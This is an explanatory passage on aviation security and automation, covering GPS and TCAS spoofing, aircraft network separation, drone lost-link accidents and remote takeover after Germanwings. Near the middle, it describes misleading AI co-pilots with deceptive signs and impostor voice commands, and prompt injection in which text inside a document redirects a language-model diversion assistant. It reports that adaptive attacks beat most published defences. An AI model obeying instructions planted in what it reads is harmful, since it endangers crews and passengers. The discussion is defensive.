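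Authentication adds a digital signature to the satellite's message, so a receiver can reject a message that somebody else wrote. Europe's Galileo satellites already transmit such signatures, but a receiver has to be able to check them. An attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay, which falsifies the distances without changing the message. Directional antennas reduce reception from below, where most hostile transmitters are, and keep it strong towards the satellites overhead. Both defences would make false positions rarer, but the map and the terrain warning would still depend on one source.

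Crew procedures provide an independent check only if they have pilots use a source that spoofing can't affect. Comparing the map with a beacon can reveal the error, but comparing one GPS receiver with the other is of little use. Pilots can also compare GPS time with an ordinary watch, and set the aircraft's clock to run on its own before entering an affected area.

These procedures require time, fuel and attention. EASA tells airlines to plan for longer approaches and possible holding and, where possible, to have procedures for the whole route that don't rely on satellites. Over an ocean, the loss of data messages can force crews back to long-range voice radio. Controllers then have to keep aircraft farther apart, which may push some aircraft to less efficient altitudes.

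EASA also recommends that airlines check their backups before flying into affected regions. Airlines may normally dispatch an aircraft with certain equipment out of order if something else can take its place. For flights into these regions, however, any system that backs up GPS should be working, and any substitute for broken equipment should not rely on satellites. The only exception is a single flight to a place where engineers can make the repair.

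## Attacks on collision-warning systems and aircraft computers

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a conventional automated system on almost every airliner, keeps working when satellite positions are false because it measures the distance to other aircraft itself. If a collision is near, it instructs the crew to climb or descend. But it accepts radio replies without checking who sent them, and pilots have to act on its instructions within seconds.

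### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

TCAS regularly sends a radio query to nearby aircraft. Their transponders reply with their altitude, and the time the reply takes gives the distance. An FAA guide on SKYbrary explains that TCAS decides when to act mainly by time:

*time to closest approach ≈ distance ÷ closing speed*

At cruising altitude, the crew hears "Traffic, traffic" when about 48 seconds remain and gets an instruction at 35 seconds. For two airliners closing at 900 knots, those times correspond to 12 and 8.75 nautical miles. The instruction is formally called a resolution advisory, although crews have to treat it as an order. The two aircraft agree on directions as follows:

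1. The first TCAS unit to identify a threat calculates how far apart the aircraft would pass if its own aircraft climbed or descended, and picks a direction.
2. It transmits that choice, which limits the other unit to the opposite direction.
3. If both units choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.
4. Both keep checking the predicted gap, and can call for a faster climb or descent, or reverse direction.

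The pilot flying disconnects the autopilot and should start the manoeuvre within five seconds, usually aiming for a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If the system reverses the direction of the manoeuvre, the pilot has only two and a half seconds to respond.

AVweb's *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed*, an October 2026 feature promoting additional traffic displays, credits TCAS with preventing a collision between two airliners over Atlanta that summer. It also cites a study in which nearly half of pilots responded weakly or incorrectly.

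### Überlingen and the rule to follow TCAS

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft while also guiding a late arrival to another airport, which required moving between two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance work had disabled the controller's visual conflict alert. It had also disabled the telephones, so a German controller who saw the danger could not get through. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reconstructs the last 50 seconds.

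| Time before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 s | Both crews hear "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 s | Controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 s | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 s | Controller repeats the order to descend |
| 22 s | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 19 s | Controller tells the Tupolev that the other aircraft is to its right; it is to the left |
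| 13 s | Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent while the controller is busy at the other screen |
| 8 s | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 s | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

A copilot in the Tupolev pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but a colleague answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed its TCAS instruction. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German investigators at BFU, shows that they switched off the autopilot within about two seconds.

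The Boeing lost about 1,100 feet before the collision. If the Tupolev had started climbing at 1,500 feet per minute five seconds after its collision-warning system told it to, it would have gained about 775 feet, leaving a gap of nearly 1,900 feet. The aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had obeyed only the controller, because the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet. They collided because the Boeing's crew followed the warning system while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller.

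TCAS is the better source for all crews to follow because the units on the two aircraft coordinate directly. The controller didn't know that TCAS had instructed the Boeing to descend. Investigators also reasoned that TCAS gives an instruction only when ordinary separation has failed, and that checking with a controller could use up the remaining time. The Tupolev crew's manual put air traffic control first, while the Boeing operator's followed clear US guidance to obey TCAS. In January 2001, two Japan Air Lines aircraft had narrowly avoided a collision after both crews descended, one on a controller's instruction and the other on TCAS's.

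After Überlingen, the German investigators recommended that international rules give TCAS priority over air traffic control. The FAA guide now tells crews to follow TCAS if a controller's instruction conflicts with it, and tells controllers not to contradict a TCAS manoeuvre that a crew has reported. Newer TCAS software can also reverse an instruction when one crew ignores it and both aircraft climb or both descend.

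The rule removes two independent checks on a false instruction. Pilots shouldn't wait for the controller's opinion, and *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security* (2016) points out that controllers aren't allowed to interfere. The guide lets a crew disregard an instruction if following it would endanger the flight, or if the pilots can clearly see the other aircraft and keep away from it. The second exception doesn't help with a false aircraft, because the pilots have nothing to see, and not seeing an aircraft doesn't prove that none is there.

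A TCAS manoeuvre normally changes altitude by 300 to 500 feet, while cruising airliners may be only 1,000 feet apart vertically. A false instruction could close up to half of that gap, although TCAS would still react to a real aircraft nearby. A disrupted landing or injuries from an abrupt manoeuvre seem more likely than a collision.

Repeated false warnings could do more lasting harm if they lead a pilot to turn off the system's instructions. *Safety vs. Security* (2019) describes a setting that leaves the "Traffic" alerts on but stops all instructions to climb or descend, both false and real.

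### The January 2025 security advisory

Researchers had long suspected that someone could insert false aircraft into TCAS, but earlier attempts had failed because its distance measurements depend on precise timing. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024), in *On a Collision Course*, reported the first working demonstration. Using certified aircraft equipment in a laboratory, they made false aircraft appear and triggered avoidance instructions. They calculated that the attack could work from up to 4.2 km away. A ground transmitter with that range could not reach an airliner cruising at 10 km, so aircraft flying low near airports are more exposed.

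The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory on 21 January 2025 about two weaknesses in TCAS II. They affect versions up to 7.1, the current standard on airliners.

| | False aircraft | Disabled instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Aircraft that don't exist appear on the display and may trigger instructions | TCAS stops telling the crew to climb or descend |
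| Equipment affected | TCAS II up to version 7.1 | The same, with transponders built to an older standard |
| Remedy | None available | Newer transponder, or replacement of TCAS with its successor, ACAS X |
| Severity score (out of 10) | 6.0 | 7.1 |

The second weakness comes from a function that lets a ground station reduce the sensitivity of TCAS. The FAA guide notes that pilots, controllers and the agency never agreed on its use, and that it isn't used in US airspace. Attackers can still use it to disable a working safety system. This attack could also be harder to notice than a false aircraft, because the crew might discover the loss only when TCAS gave no instruction in a real emergency.

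CISA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (2025) describes both weaknesses as exploitable in a laboratory but unlikely to be exploited elsewhere, because an attack needs very specific conditions. CISA knew of no public case of exploitation. For the second weakness, replacing the transponder is more practical than waiting for ACAS X, which Longo and colleagues expected only in the 2030s. In simulations they cite, false aircraft triggered ACAS X alerts in 44% to 79% of cases, with an average altitude change of 590 feet, so ACAS X may not fix the first weakness.

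### The false alerts near Washington

On 1 March 2025, less than six weeks after the advisory, crews landing at Reagan Washington National Airport began receiving warnings about aircraft that weren't there. The crews had good reason to take the warnings seriously, because an airliner and an Army helicopter had collided near the airport a month earlier, killing 67 people.

Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Target*, reconstructed the events from radio recordings and the aircraft's broadcasts. Ten aircraft received alerts over about three hours. Eight were told to descend, typically while flying at about 1,200 feet, and three broke off their landings. The supposed intruder always appeared at nearly the same altitude, above the aircraft and usually within a few hundred metres. Visibility was good, but pilots saw no intruder and controllers had none on radar.

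The best-supported explanation for the alerts is interference from US government counter-drone equipment. In a U.S. House of Representatives (2025) letter, Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson relayed the FAA's finding that a Secret Service system at a nearby military site had caused them. According to the FAA, the Secret Service had operated the system outside agreed limits and without the required notice. Fortune (2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz told a hearing that Secret Service and Navy testing had "inadvertently" caused the alerts despite an FAA warning. The acting head of the FAA confirmed Cruz's account, according to FlightGlobal.

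Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reports that the agency denied testing such equipment that day. The denial may not entirely contradict the FAA, because the equipment could have been used against a suspected drone rather than tested. Larsen and Thompson asked about that possibility.

Longo and colleagues go further and call the events evidence of a cyberattack. Their data make a fault in the aircraft very unlikely, since eight aircraft of several ages and types would have had to develop it on the same morning. They also produced a similar false aircraft in a shielded laboratory. But neither result shows who was transmitting or why, and the researchers accept that a ground transmitter also fits the counter-drone explanation. Nothing published establishes hostile intent. It also remains unclear how the equipment produced such a consistent false aircraft, since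 one might expect ordinary interference to hide real aircraft instead of creating a false one.

The alerts weaken the reassurance in CISA's advisory because they show that a false aircraft can disrupt landings outside a laboratory, whether or not anyone intends it. As a defence, Longo and colleagues propose locating the transmitter from the alert data that aircraft already broadcast. Using only two encounters from the Washington data, their method narrowed the source to an area of about 4.3 square kilometres. Controllers could have used this result to warn later arrivals or send them to another runway.

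### Separating passengers from the flight controls

An attacker can send false replies to an aircraft's collision-warning system (TCAS) without breaking into its computers, since the system's antenna is meant to receive replies. Attacking the flight controls through an onboard computer is harder, because designers divide an airliner's computers into separate networks.

| Network | What it carries | Who can normally reach it |
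|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Entertainment and Wi-Fi | Anyone on board |
| Airline | Maintenance records, company messages, crew tablets | Crew, engineers and ground staff |
| Aircraft control | Flight controls, navigation and engine data | Aircraft systems, and engineers loading software on the ground |

Some data still has to cross between them. For example, the map on a passenger's screen needs the aircraft's position, which a one-way link can supply without letting the screen send commands back. Maintenance often needs traffic in both directions, so a gateway has to check what passes through.

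Separation gives less protection against a compromised supplier. Aircraft can check the digital signature on new software before accepting it, but a harmful update signed by the supplier would pass. If the same update goes to the main computer and its backup, both could fail together.

Since 2021, European certification rules have required new airliner designs to be protected against deliberate electronic interference. Separate rules, known as Part-IS, require aviation organisations to assess and manage their information-security risks and to report serious incidents. Part-IS has applied to manufacturers since October 2025 and to airlines, maintenance companies and air traffic services since February 2026.

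The FAA has long set cybersecurity requirements through special conditions for individual aircraft types. The 2008 conditions for the Boeing 787 required its design to keep passengers from accessing critical systems. Airlines flying aircraft with such conditions also need a network security programme. In August 2024 the FAA proposed replacing this case-by-case approach with general rules for airliners, engines and propellers. The existing special conditions apply to the aircraft they were written for whether or not the proposal is adopted.

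### Claims about hacked flight controls

There is no public proof that an attacker has taken over the flight controls of an airliner carrying passengers. The best-known claim dates from 2015, when an FBI agent wrote in a search-warrant application that the security researcher Chris Roberts had described using an airliner's entertainment system to make the plane climb. Roberts said the account took his remarks out of context, and no flight data confirmed the claim.

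Two later cases involved real security research but also didn't demonstrate control of an aircraft. In 2017 Robert Hickey, a US Homeland Security official, said his team had remotely broken into systems on a parked Boeing 757 the year before. The details were classified, and Boeing denied that the test had exposed a weakness in the aircraft. In 2019 the researcher Ruben Santamarta described flaws in software for a 787 network that handles crew information and maintenance. He argued that attackers might be able to use the flaws to reach more critical systems, but didn't demonstrate this on an aircraft. Boeing said other protections prevented such an attack.

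These cases justify testing the barriers between networks, but secrecy makes outside checking difficult. They are much weaker evidence than the TCAS demonstration, which used certified equipment and produced a visible effect. An attacker may not need access to the flight controls, because satellite spoofing can turn an aircraft that is following a false position, and a false TCAS instruction can lead the pilot to move the controls.

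### How a pilot would know, and what is left to fly with

A cockpit alert can warn the pilot that a computer has failed, but software altered by an attacker may still indicate that it is working normally. Its self-test proves little if the attacker could have changed the test too. The pilot is more likely to notice a symptom, such as an unexplained turn or a display that differs from a standby instrument.

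An attack and an ordinary fault could produce the same symptom, and the pilot usually doesn't need to know which it is. A sensible procedure would start with stopping the unwanted action, then checking attitude and speed against an independent source. Engineers on the ground can find out later whether it was an attack. But the crew should tell controllers if they suspect one, because other aircraft may have the same problem.

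Taking over depends on three things working together:

*chance that the takeover works = chance the switch works × chance the displays are right × chance the controls respond*

If a takeover needed three components to work, and each had a 99.9% chance of working and failed independently, the takeover would work about 99.7% of the time. That figure no longer applies if all three depend on one compromised computer, because a single attack can make them all fail.

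| Needed for the takeover | Weak design | More independent design |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect switch | Asks the assistant's software to stop | Cuts power to the assistant's motor or blocks its commands |
| Displays | Show only data that the assistant has processed | Include standby instruments with their own sensors and power |
| Control path | Sends the pilot's commands through the assistant's computer | Uses a separate computer or a mechanical link |

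The cutout switches on the 737 MAX met the first test, but after using them, the Ethiopian Airlines crew could not turn the trim wheel. An independent switch also has to leave the pilot with controls that work at the aircraft's actual speed and load.

Fly-by-wire makes it harder to keep the pilot's controls fully independent of a compromised computer, because the pilot's commands normally pass through computers. The pilot can switch off an added assistant fairly easily if it sends commands through a separate unit that the pilot can isolate. But if an attacker had compromised the flight control computers themselves, there might be no simple way to switch to manual flight. The Airbus practice of installing a second type of computer with different software helps, provided no single person or update can alter both.

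A company could run a test that simulates an AI co-pilot that fails to disconnect and shows false data. The test should measure whether pilots can still hold a safe attitude and reach a runway, as well as whether the disconnect button works.

### Misleading an AI co-pilot without breaking in

An attacker can cause a machine-learning assistant to make errors without changing its software, by feeding it misleading images, sound or text. Its self-checks may find nothing wrong, and restarting it won't help if the misleading input is still there.

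In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, showed that signs with misleading text could influence the decisions of models that interpret both images and language. Their tests included a simulated drone choosing where to make an emergency landing. The results show that a camera isn't automatically a trustworthy check on a false satellite position, but not that a sign could divert an airliner, whose runway-recognition software might not read text at all. Comparing the camera image with the landing beams and the radar altimeter would make it harder to mislead the whole aircraft.

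Voice instructions are simpler to fake, because ordinary aviation radio doesn't authenticate the speaker. In 2016 a man posing as a controller caused an airliner to break off its landing in Melbourne. An assistant like Merlin Pilot, which turns controllers' words into flight commands, could accept an impostor's instruction just as a human might. The readback would expose the impostor only if the real controller heard it. The assistant could also check the instruction against terrain, traffic and the cleared route, and ask the pilot about anything unusual.

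A language model can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. A diversion assistant should use the facts in a weather report or airport notice, but the text should never be able to change the assistant's task. Training a model to ignore such instructions helps, but it isn't enough for a safety-critical system. In October 2025, a team including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences against malicious instructions. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

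That result comes from general-purpose models, and an aircraft assistant with a narrow task would give an attacker fewer opportunities. It is still a reason to limit what a misled assistant can do. A conventional check on runway length and a requirement for the pilot's approval would both help, but neither would reliably stop a plausible but unnecessary diversion to a suitable airport. To catch such a diversion, the pilot needs to see the original message and confirm it through another channel, such as a call to the airline or a different controller.

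## Remote pilots and lost data links

The pilot of a remotely piloted aircraft is on the ground and can control the aircraft only while a radio link is working. An airline pilot who doubts a message from the ground can keep flying while checking it. Some proposals would give airliners a similar radio link, so that someone on the ground could help a lone pilot or take control from a dangerous one.

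### What the control link carries

The uplink carries the pilot's commands to the aircraft, and the downlink returns its status and camera images. The two links can fail separately. If only the downlink fails, the aircraft still receives the pilot's commands, but the pilot can't see what it is doing. "Lost link" usually refers to the uplink. NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), on a drone crash in Arizona, defines it as the point at which the aircraft no longer receives commands from its ground station.

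Engineers describe a link's performance with several measures. Delay is the time between a pilot's command and its visible result. A satellite in geostationary orbit is about 35,800 km above the equator. The command has to travel up to it and down to the aircraft, and the picture has to come back the same way:

*shortest delay = 4 × 35,800 ÷ 300,000 ≈ 0.48 seconds*

A half-second delay matters little when a pilot is choosing a new heading, but it makes landing by hand very difficult. Military crews therefore usually land large drones over a direct radio link from a station near the runway.

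Availability is the share of time that the link works, and continuity is the chance that a working link will last until the end of an operation. A link with 99.9% availability is down for nearly nine hours a year. That could be one long outage or more than 31,000 one-second gaps. A one-second gap would hardly matter in cruise but might matter during a landing.

Encryption and authentication let an aircraft reject an outsider's commands, but they don't stop jamming. They also fail if an attacker steals the keys or takes over the ground station, because the false commands then look genuine. Friendly crews can also disrupt a link. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* describes an American drone that lost its uplink while rolling out after landing in Kuwait in 2020, because another crew was trying to launch a second drone on the same frequency. The first drone veered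 off the runway and suffered catastrophic damage.

### From the timer to the pre-planned route

The drone in Arizona was a Predator B, also called the MQ-9, with a 66-foot wingspan and enough fuel for more than 30 hours. In 2006 its lost-link procedure worked as follows:

1. The uplink stopped and a timer started, so that a brief gap would not set off the procedure.
2. When the timer ran out, the aircraft turned to a preset heading and climbed at full power for 51 seconds. It skipped this step if it was already close to its lost-link altitude or above it.
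3. It flew to a point 2.5 nautical miles away, and had up to 30 minutes to reach the lost-link altitude.
4. It then followed a stored route of positions and altitudes.
5. If the link came back, the pilot regained control.
6. If the link never came back, the aircraft couldn't land. It flew on until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the route.

Among later drones, the MQ-9A has an automatic landing function, and the larger RQ-4B Global Hawk can fly a stored approach back to its base.

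The safety of the stored route depends on how well it was planned. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the drone's operator, US Customs and Border Protection, criticises the lack of any standard, safety-based method for choosing routes. A contractor had taken the coordinates from a website where some satellite images were up to three years old. Pilots didn't know which way the aircraft would first turn. The operator had also changed routes without telling air traffic controllers, who can keep other aircraft away from a drone that has lost its link only if they know where it will go.

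In the Arizona crash, the crew used the procedure to try to rescue an aircraft that had another fault. The pilot's console had frozen, so the pilot switched control to the camera operator's console. A lever on that console normally adjusts the camera but controls the fuel when the console is used to fly the aircraft, and it was in the cutoff position. The pilot had skipped the checklist that would have caught this, so the engine stopped.

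Nobody in the control room understood why the aircraft was descending. They switched off the ground transmitter to make it climb and fly its lost-link route, but it could do neither without engine power. The aircraft had shut down its satellite backup link and transponder to save its battery. It descended below the range of the direct radio link and crashed within 100 yards of a house.

### Kanoya: the link came back too soon

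On 22 August 2023, an MQ-9A landed at Kanoya Air Base in Japan. The pilot, who had more than 1,500 flight hours on this type of aircraft, had planned an automatic landing but took over because the aircraft was too high. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* gives the sequence of events to the second.

| Time after touchdown | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Aircraft touches down normally; pilot moves the throttle to idle |
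| 3 s | Uplink fails, with a loud beep and a red warning; aircraft sets full power to go around |
| 12 s | Aircraft lifts off |
| 18 s | Uplink returns; aircraft obeys the pilot's throttle, which is still at idle |
| 22 s | Aircraft stalls |
| 29 s | Pilot applies full throttle and commands a steep nose-up attitude, which deepens the stall |
| 33 s | Aircraft hits the runway |

Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft, worth $21.5 million, was a total loss.

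The automation had handled the lost link correctly, and the aircraft was climbing away when the pilot unknowingly regained control. The crew had 15 seconds to prepare for the link's return. They should have set full throttle to match the aircraft, or switched off the ground antenna to keep the link from returning. They noticed that the aircraft was going around but apparently didn't realise that the lost-link logic was flying it.

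The investigator blamed the loss of the uplink and the crew's failure to follow the procedure. Poor equipment also contributed, as the ground antenna was misaligned and an antenna cable on the aircraft was close to complete failure, although engineers had replaced it ten days earlier. Because of the faulty cable, the crew was using a less suitable antenna. The crew had had link problems every day of their deployment, which should have prepared them but may also have made the warning seem routine.

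The design deserves more of the blame than the investigator gave it. It relied on a pilot to copy the automation's throttle setting within seconds, and then accepted an idle setting that would obviously stall a climbing aircraft. Airline pilots review the aircraft's state before handing over control aloud. The drone could have held its climb until the pilot's throttle matched or the pilot accepted control. A proposal after the Arizona crash would have blocked switching between consoles whose levers were set differently. Seventeen years later, a pilot could still regain control through a restored link with the throttle in the wrong position.

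A Global Hawk crashed in 2021 after its pilot failed to disconnect a frozen workstation. *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation (Abridged)*, from the British aviation-safety charity CHIRP, explains that the aircraft headed home on its stored route when the workstation froze, but didn't descend as planned because the station was still connected. A second crew took control but changed only the altitude instead of sending a new route. The aircraft began its final approach about 4,000 feet too high, overshot, and crashed in a field 6.8 miles from the runway. CHIRP thinks the pilots fell behind because they didn't understand the aircraft's logic.

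Accident reports like these can't show how often links fail or how dangerous a failure usually is, because they leave out losses that end in an uneventful reconnection. The daily problems at Kanoya suggest that such losses can be common. Useful safety statistics would include the rate of all lost links per flight hour, how long each loss lasted, and what happened when the link returned.

### NASA's experiments with a first officer on the ground

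NASA has studied whether an airliner's second pilot could work from the ground. In an early experiment, crews flew a simulator either side by side or apart, with an intercom between them. Crews flew equally well either way, but the separated pilots were more often unsure what their colleague had done or was about to do.

In *Effectiveness of Advanced Collaboration Tools on Crew Communication in Reduced Crew Operations*, Ligda, Fischer and colleagues tested a remedy with 18 two-pilot crews in a Boeing 737 simulator. The crews flew 108 flights with problems such as a sick passenger or a fire in a wheel well, and each flight ended in a diversion. On some flights, both pilots were in the cockpit. On the others, the captain started alone and called for help when the first problem appeared. The first officer then did the second pilot's usual work from a ground station with its own controls.

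Every crew flew with both pilots on board, with the pilots separated and using only an intercom, and with the pilots separated but using extra tools as well. The extra tools were video, shared charts and panels that showed who was responsible for the speed, heading, altitude and radio. No flight ended in an accident, and the arrangement made no significant difference to performance. Crews chose the airport that expert pilots preferred on 78% of flights with both pilots on board, 81% with only the intercom and 78% with the extra tools.

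With the tools, crews spent 76 seconds longer talking to each other, and more of the talk consisted of acknowledgements and discussion of decisions. Ligda and colleagues interpret this as a sign of better coordination. ALPA, the US pilots' union, argues that replacing gestures and glances with speech gives the pilot too much extra work. The results are consistent with both interpretations. None of the 108 flights had an accident, but the true accident rate on flights this difficult could still be as high as one in 36 (at 95% confidence).

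Having a ground pilot for every flight would be too expensive, so another experiment tested whether a pilot could step in without having followed the flight. In *Pilot situation awareness and its implications for single pilot operations*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues (2015) had 35 commercial pilots each work through six emergencies at a ground station. In some emergencies, the pilot had already been looking after ten flights, including the one in trouble, while in others the pilot had never seen the flight before.

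Previous contact with the flight did not significantly affect the pilots' workload while helping or how effective they felt. Pilots who had no previous contact with the flight answered questions about the situation in 5.0 seconds on average, compared with 6.7 seconds for those who had watched it without talking to its captain. Some pilots who had been handling several flights confused one aircraft's problem with another's.

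All these emergencies happened in cruise. Brandt and colleagues warn that a ground pilot could take too long to catch up during an aborted takeoff or landing, and they suggest having one in place for every departure and arrival. They also assumed a fast broadband link, so the experiment doesn't show what a captain would do after losing contact with the ground pilot during a diversion.

### A ground adviser and a ground pilot

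NASA's ground operators could set the autopilot and the navigation computer. In Brandt's experiment, they could do everything a first officer does except fly by hand. An airline could instead employ an adviser with no access to the controls, much like today's dispatchers, who help crews plan and change their routes.

| Situation | Ground adviser | Ground pilot with control |
|---|---|---|
| Link working | Checks weather and suggests a route or airport | Can also change the aircraft's path |
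| Data link lost, pilot on board is fit | Can still advise by voice if the radio works | Can only advise by voice |
| Data link lost, pilot on board is incapacitated | Can warn controllers and rescuers | Can warn controllers and rescuers |

A ground pilot is most useful when the pilot on board can't fly, but losing the data link also does the most harm then. An aircraft that relied on a ground pilot would still need an onboard system that could land it without the link, such as Garmin Autoland.

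Help from the ground can still be useful. Schmid and Stanton (2019), in *The Training of Operators in SPO*, cite analyses that ruled out flying an airliner with one pilot and no ground support, because that setup handles safety and security problems less well. In the European project SAFELAND, Martins, Lieb and colleagues simulated how people on the ground could help land an airliner whose only pilot had become incapacitated. But the airliner has to be able to manage without this support, because depending on it would add a new way for the flight to fail.

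### Germanwings 9525 and remote takeover

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus A320 locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. According to the official French report (BEA, 2016), the captain left the cockpit at 9:30:24, and 29 seconds later the autopilot's selected altitude changed from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest possible setting. That left 10 minutes and 13 seconds to intervene before the aircraft hit the ground.

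The autopilot stayed on throughout and followed the co-pilot's inputs. Envelope protection couldn't help, because the aircraft never left its flight envelope. Nearly three minutes into the descent, a controller asked the crew what altitude they were cleared for and got no answer. Civil and military controllers called more than a dozen times, while people outside the cockpit knocked on the door and then tried to break it down.

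Three weeks later, the head of German air traffic control, Klaus Dieter Scheurle, urged the industry to develop a way for ground staff to take over an airliner and land it in an emergency. He didn't call it the simplest solution and expected it to take until the next decade, according to Huebner and Bryan (2015), in *German air controllers urge remote control of planes after crash*.

The timing supports the proposal. Suppose ground staff needed three minutes after the first unanswered call to conclude that the crew would not respond, one more to get permission and another to connect. They would have taken control more than two minutes before impact, with the aircraft roughly 8,000 feet above the crash site.

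Other attacks happen too fast for any procedure that begins with an unanswered radio call. On 30 September 2026, a flydubai co-pilot reportedly attacked the captain on a flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv with 174 people on board. The Indian Express' *Smit Machchhar’s heroism forces a rethink of cockpit safety* reports that the aircraft then dropped 14,000 feet in 29 seconds. The injured captain unlocked the cockpit door, passengers overpowered the co-pilot, and the aircraft landed safely.

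Ground staff could also misjudge what they see. A crew that loses cabin pressure puts on oxygen masks, descends quickly and may not answer the radio for a while, which looks much like the start of the Germanwings descent. NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, objected that only the pilots have all the facts in an emergency and that it would be extremely hard to decide who is accountable and when to activate the system.

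Because deliberate crashes are so rare, even a few mistakes could cancel out the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot deliberately crashes one flight in 100 million and that remote takeover would prevent half of these crashes. If ground staff wrongly took over one flight in a million, and one in 100 of those takeovers ended in a crash, the system would cause twice as many crashes as it prevented:

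*crashes prevented = 0.5 × 1 in 100 million = 1 in 200 million flights*

*crashes caused = 1 in a million × 1 in 100 = 1 in 100 million flights*

The German pilots' union warned that remote control could be abused, and its British counterpart warned that any remote control system would be vulnerable. A stolen key or a corrupt employee at a control centre might threaten every aircraft with the system, whereas a dangerous pilot can crash only one.

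The hardest problem is deciding who can override whom. Letting pilots cancel a remote takeover would also let the pilot it is meant to stop cancel it, but without that power a healthy crew has no defence against a hijacked link or a mistake on the ground. In 2006 Boeing patented a system that pilots can't cancel. Mint's *In a world of drones and self-driving cars, can technology secure flights* describes a system that would shut the pilots out and pass control to a pilot on the ground by encrypted satellite link, though nobody has put it into an airliner.

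The cockpit door already poses the same dilemma. In case the pilots have collapsed, cabin crew can enter an emergency code that opens the door after 15 seconds if nobody inside responds. To keep hijackers out, a pilot can deny entry, which also disables the keypad for five minutes at a time. After the crash, European airlines began requiring two people in the cockpit at all times. The French investigators recommended stricter medical checks for pilots but no change to the locks, according to Gulf Times' *Clearer rules on pilots mental health sought*.

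A more limited system would avoid some of these dangers. Ground staff could be allowed only to start an automatic landing at an airport chosen by the aircraft's software, so someone who hijacked the link could force a diversion but couldn't steer. Onboard software could also reject any autopilot altitude below the surrounding mountains. This check would need no data link and would have blocked the setting used on the Germanwings flight, although the co-pilot could still have switched off the autopilot and descended by hand.

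Boeing seems to favour onboard safeguards. It plans to give its next generation of airliners automated protections that make a deliberate crash harder but leave the final decision to the pilots, according to m24.ru's *WSJ*, a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026. A determined pilot could presumably still defeat these protections, but they might give a colleague time to get back into the cockpit.

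### Rules and civil projects in late 2026

International standards for companies that fly remotely piloted aircraft across borders began to apply on 26 November 2026. ICAO's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems* explains that operators need a special certificate. Related standards cover airworthiness, communications and pilot licences. Countries implement them through their own rules, as Fiji did in its Civil Aviation Authority's *Operation of Aircraft* (2025).

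In 2026, ICAO was still finalising its provisions for fitting remotely piloted aircraft into ordinary air traffic, according to Unmanned Airspace. The airworthiness standards are a basis for certifying aircraft for cargo and for jobs such as surveying, and Freight News reports that ICAO left passenger aircraft for later work. Neither the provisions nor the standards authorise people on the ground to take over a conventional airliner.

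Civil developers want each person on the ground to supervise several aircraft. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* reports that the US company Wisk and NASA simulated one supervisor overseeing three autonomous aircraft among normal traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area, and measured response times, workload and awareness. If all three aircraft depended on the same ground station, a failure there could send them all into their lost-link procedures at the same time, and air traffic controllers would have to make room for all three.

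### Flying safely without the remote pilot

A remote pilot will sometimes lose contact with the aircraft without warning. An operator whose aircraft fly a total of 1,000 hours a day, with links that work 99.99% of the time, should expect about six minutes of lost link a day. An aircraft can stall or hit the ground in much less time, so it has to be able to hold a safe attitude and speed, stay clear of terrain, and follow a path that controllers can predict without its pilot.

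How long it must manage alone depends on more than the radio:

*time it can fly safely alone > time to restore the link + time for the pilot to catch up*

At Kanoya, the link took 15 seconds to return, and the pilot took another 11 to apply full power. The aircraft could fly itself while the link was down, but its automatic control ended when the link returned. If an outage outlasts the fuel, the aircraft has to land itself or reach a place where a crash would hurt nobody.

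The lost-link route also has to work without satellite navigation, because a jammer near an airport could block the control link and the GPS signal at the same time. The aircraft would then have to follow its stored route using its inertial system or ground beacons.
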